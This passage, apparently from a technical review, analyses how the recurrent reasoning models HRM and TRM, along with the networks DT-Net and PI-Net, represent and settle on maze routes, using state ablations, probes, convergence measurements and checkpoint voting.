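The zeroing results suggest that z_H is more important and the copying results suggest that z_L is, but the two interventions test different things. Zeroing a state shows whether the model can work without its contents. Copying in a state from another maze gives the model false contents, and shows which state has more influence when the two conflict.

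An example with invented numbers shows how both results can hold. In the example, z_L adds 2 to the "route" score of a cell on the correct route if z_L contains that route, and subtracts 2 if it contains a route that avoids the cell. z_H adds or subtracts 1 in the same way, and the model marks the cell as part of the route whenever the total is positive.

| Change | From z_L | From z_H | Total | Cell marked? |
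|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | +1 | +3 | yes |
| z_L zeroed | 0 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| z_H zeroed | +2 | 0 | +2 | yes |
| z_L from another maze | −2 | +1 | −1 | no |
| z_H from another maze | +2 | −1 | +1 | yes |

Either state is enough when the other is empty, but when the two conflict, the result follows z_L. In HRM, the output layer reads only z_H, an important difference between the states that the toy model leaves out. When z_H is zero at the start of the last step, HRM has only two high-level updates to rebuild it. That would explain why zeroing z_H does so much damage at step 15 and so little at step 12, when three more steps follow.

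Zeroing z_H at every step also does less damage than the 32.5-point drop suggests. It lowers cell accuracy by only 0.8 points, or about seven cells in a grid of 900. Most of the route remains, but in a third of the mazes it is no longer unbroken.

The run with z_H zeroed at every step also gives the best evidence that z_L carries part of the route between outer steps. Only z_L passes information between steps in that run, yet 61% of the final routes are valid, compared with 24.7% after the first step of a normal run, so z_L preserves useful progress on mazes. It apparently didn't do so on Sudoku, where the same ablation left HRM with a worse answer than a normal run gives at the start.

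The two states, z_L and z_H, seem to hold overlapping copies of the route. When z_L is zeroed at every step, so that only z_H carries information forward, 85% of the routes are valid, more than when only z_L does. By the end, probes can also read the reference route from either state with nearly 99% accuracy.

It is less clear why a z_L copied from another maze does so much harm, because it carries that maze's layout as well as its route. Probes detect walls perfectly from both states but identify junctions better from z_L (91.0% at the last step) than from z_H (84.4%). The model may fail because it combines two sets of corridors, rather than because it follows the wrong route. Copying z_L between two versions of the same maze with different starts and goals would change the route but keep the layout constant.

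HRM often can't discard what the foreign z_L contains. When z_L is copied in at step 4, only about half of the final routes are valid, even though eleven outer steps remain and every low-level update receives the correct maze. From its normal starting state, HRM does much better in just two steps. A foreign z_H had the same effect on Sudoku.

### Settling on the wrong route

TRM's maze runs settle far more completely than its Sudoku runs, including when the answer is wrong. The changes after the first few steps are too small to measure reliably at the model's usual low precision, so Krishna and colleagues repeated the runs at higher precision. These are the medians near the end of the run.

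| Final answer | Mazes | Last change in z_L, relative to its length | Gain along the direction of travel | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference route | 788 | 0.0000014 | 0.61 | 11.7 |
| Another valid route | 191 | 0.0000041 | 0.59 | 15.5 |
| No valid route | 21 | 0.0019 | 0.75 | 68.8 |

Even in the maze runs without a valid route, z_L changes by 0.2% of its length, compared with 76% in the attention version's unsolved Sudoku runs.

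Some of these runs have probably reached spurious fixed points. At most 75 of the 191 alternative routes are as short as the reference, but 96 of the 191 runs changed by no more than 0.0000041 at the last step. At least 21 runs had therefore almost stopped changing on a route that is too long. With a gain of 0.59, their remaining changes would total less than a hundred-thousandth of the state's length. Krishna and colleagues didn't run the mazes past step 16, but extra steps seem unlikely to correct such a run, although they correct many Sudokus.

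Ren and Liu explain HRM's maze failures differently, attributing most of them to instability late in the run, when the state leaves a correct answer it had already reached. They also find spurious attractors, with the same competition between a correct and a wrong point as on Sudoku, but call them rarer on mazes. They show one example of each kind of failure and give no counts.

Other results suggest that late instability is real but may not be the main cause. TRM matched the reference at some step on 806 mazes and had lost 18 of those matches by step 16. The other 194 of its 212 mismatches never matched at any step. In HRM, freezing z_H from step 4 would have prevented late losses, but it added only 0.7 points to a valid share of 92.4%. That gain is a net effect, so later steps may have spoiled more mazes than it shows while repairing others. HRM may also switch between two valid routes,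 which exact matching would count as a lost solution.

For their repeated attempts on mazes, Ren and Liu again used ten checkpoints, but swapped the start and goal instead of renaming digits. The checkpoints helped far more than the swap, the reverse of what happened on Sudoku.

| Attempts | Mazes, exact matches |
|---|---|
| One run | 74.5% |
| Ten checkpoints | 92.1% |
| Relabeled copies | 76.7% |
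| Both | 93.3% |

Swapping the ends gives only two versions of each maze, and a vote between two answers can't settle a disagreement unless one of the runs fails to stop. The swap may also change which of several shortest routes the model outputs. So the gain of 2.2 points doesn't show that maze runs are insensitive to their input.

The gain from voting across checkpoints is more surprising. The vote reaches 92.1%, close to the rate at which a single HRM already finds valid routes. Perhaps different checkpoints produce different valid routes, and the vote tends to select the one that fits the pattern in most training examples. The vote would then mostly correct which valid route HRM outputs, and rarely supply one where HRM had found none. Scoring the vote by validity would test this.

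### Cycles and larger mazes in other networks

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) studied two other maze solvers, DT-Net and PI-Net. Like HRM and TRM, both repeat one learned update, but they differ from them in design and training. DT-Net is a recurrent network that runs for a chosen number of updates. PI-Net is an implicit network, which defines its answer as a fixed point of the update and searches for it. Each has about 0.78 million parameters and was trained on 9×9 mazes.

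DT-Net and PI-Net can both solve much larger mazes if they run longer. DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99 when it made 3,000 updates. PI-Net was less accurate above 59×59, and its accuracy was the same after 1,000 updates as after 3,000, which suggests it had settled.

DT-Net doesn't always settle into a fixed point. Knutson and colleagues examined updates 3,001 to 3,400 on two mazes that it had solved correctly. Its state alternated between two points on the 19×19 maze and between two loops on the 69×69 maze. PI-Net consistently reached a fixed point. In the version they published in 2026, they conclude that networks trained to converge tend to do so on larger mazes, while others may cycle even when their answer is correct.

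A program that stops only when the state stops changing would never stop on the two mazes where DT-Net cycles. TRM's runs on Maze-Hard show no sign of such cycles, since the state barely changes at the end.

These networks are also less general than their performance on large mazes suggests. Their training mazes had no loops, and the start always had exactly one open neighbor. When the start could have several open neighbors, DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% and PI-Net's from 100% to 94%. Adding loops lowered accuracy sharply, and running more updates didn't help.

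### Are several routes explored and then pruned?

Wang and colleagues thought that HRM first explored several routes at once and then dropped the bad ones. DT-Net comes closest to doing something like this. Its answers agree with those of a method called dead-end filling on 98.8% of about 143,000 test mazes. The method starts with every open cell and repeatedly blocks any cell, other than the start and goal, that has only one open neighbor:

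```
maze         after pass 1    after pass 2
S . . G      S . . G         S . . G
# . # #      # . # #         # # # #
# . # #      # # # #         # # # #
```

Decoded grids from dead-end filling would show many corridors at first and then only the route. Even DT-Net doesn't match this method perfectly, because it often fails when the start has several neighbors, and dead-end filling would still work there.

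HRM and TRM can't be using dead-end filling alone. Every cell in a loop has at least two open neighbors, so dead-end filling never blocks them, and DT-Net likewise leaves loops in its answers. Some mazes in Maze-Hard have several routes and therefore contain loops, yet TRM returns a single valid route on 97.9% of the Maze-Hard mazes. It must have some way to choose between the sides of a loop. It often chooses a route two cells too long, which suggests that it compares lengths only approximately.

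The counts of valid routes after each outer step are too coarse to show whether either model first explores several routes and then prunes them. If it does, most of the pruning must happen within the first two outer steps. It would help to decode every inner update and measure its recall (the share of the correct route that the model has marked) and precision (the share of its marked cells that are correct), as Rodrigues and Kang already do for finished routes. A model that prunes would start with high recall and low precision, while one that extends a partial route would start with low recall and high precision.

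Even that pattern wouldn't prove that the model keeps complete alternative routes. A stronger test would use mazes with two good routes and block a cell on the one the model has chosen after the second outer step. If the states still held the other route, the model should switch to it in fewer steps than it would need to solve the altered maze from scratch.
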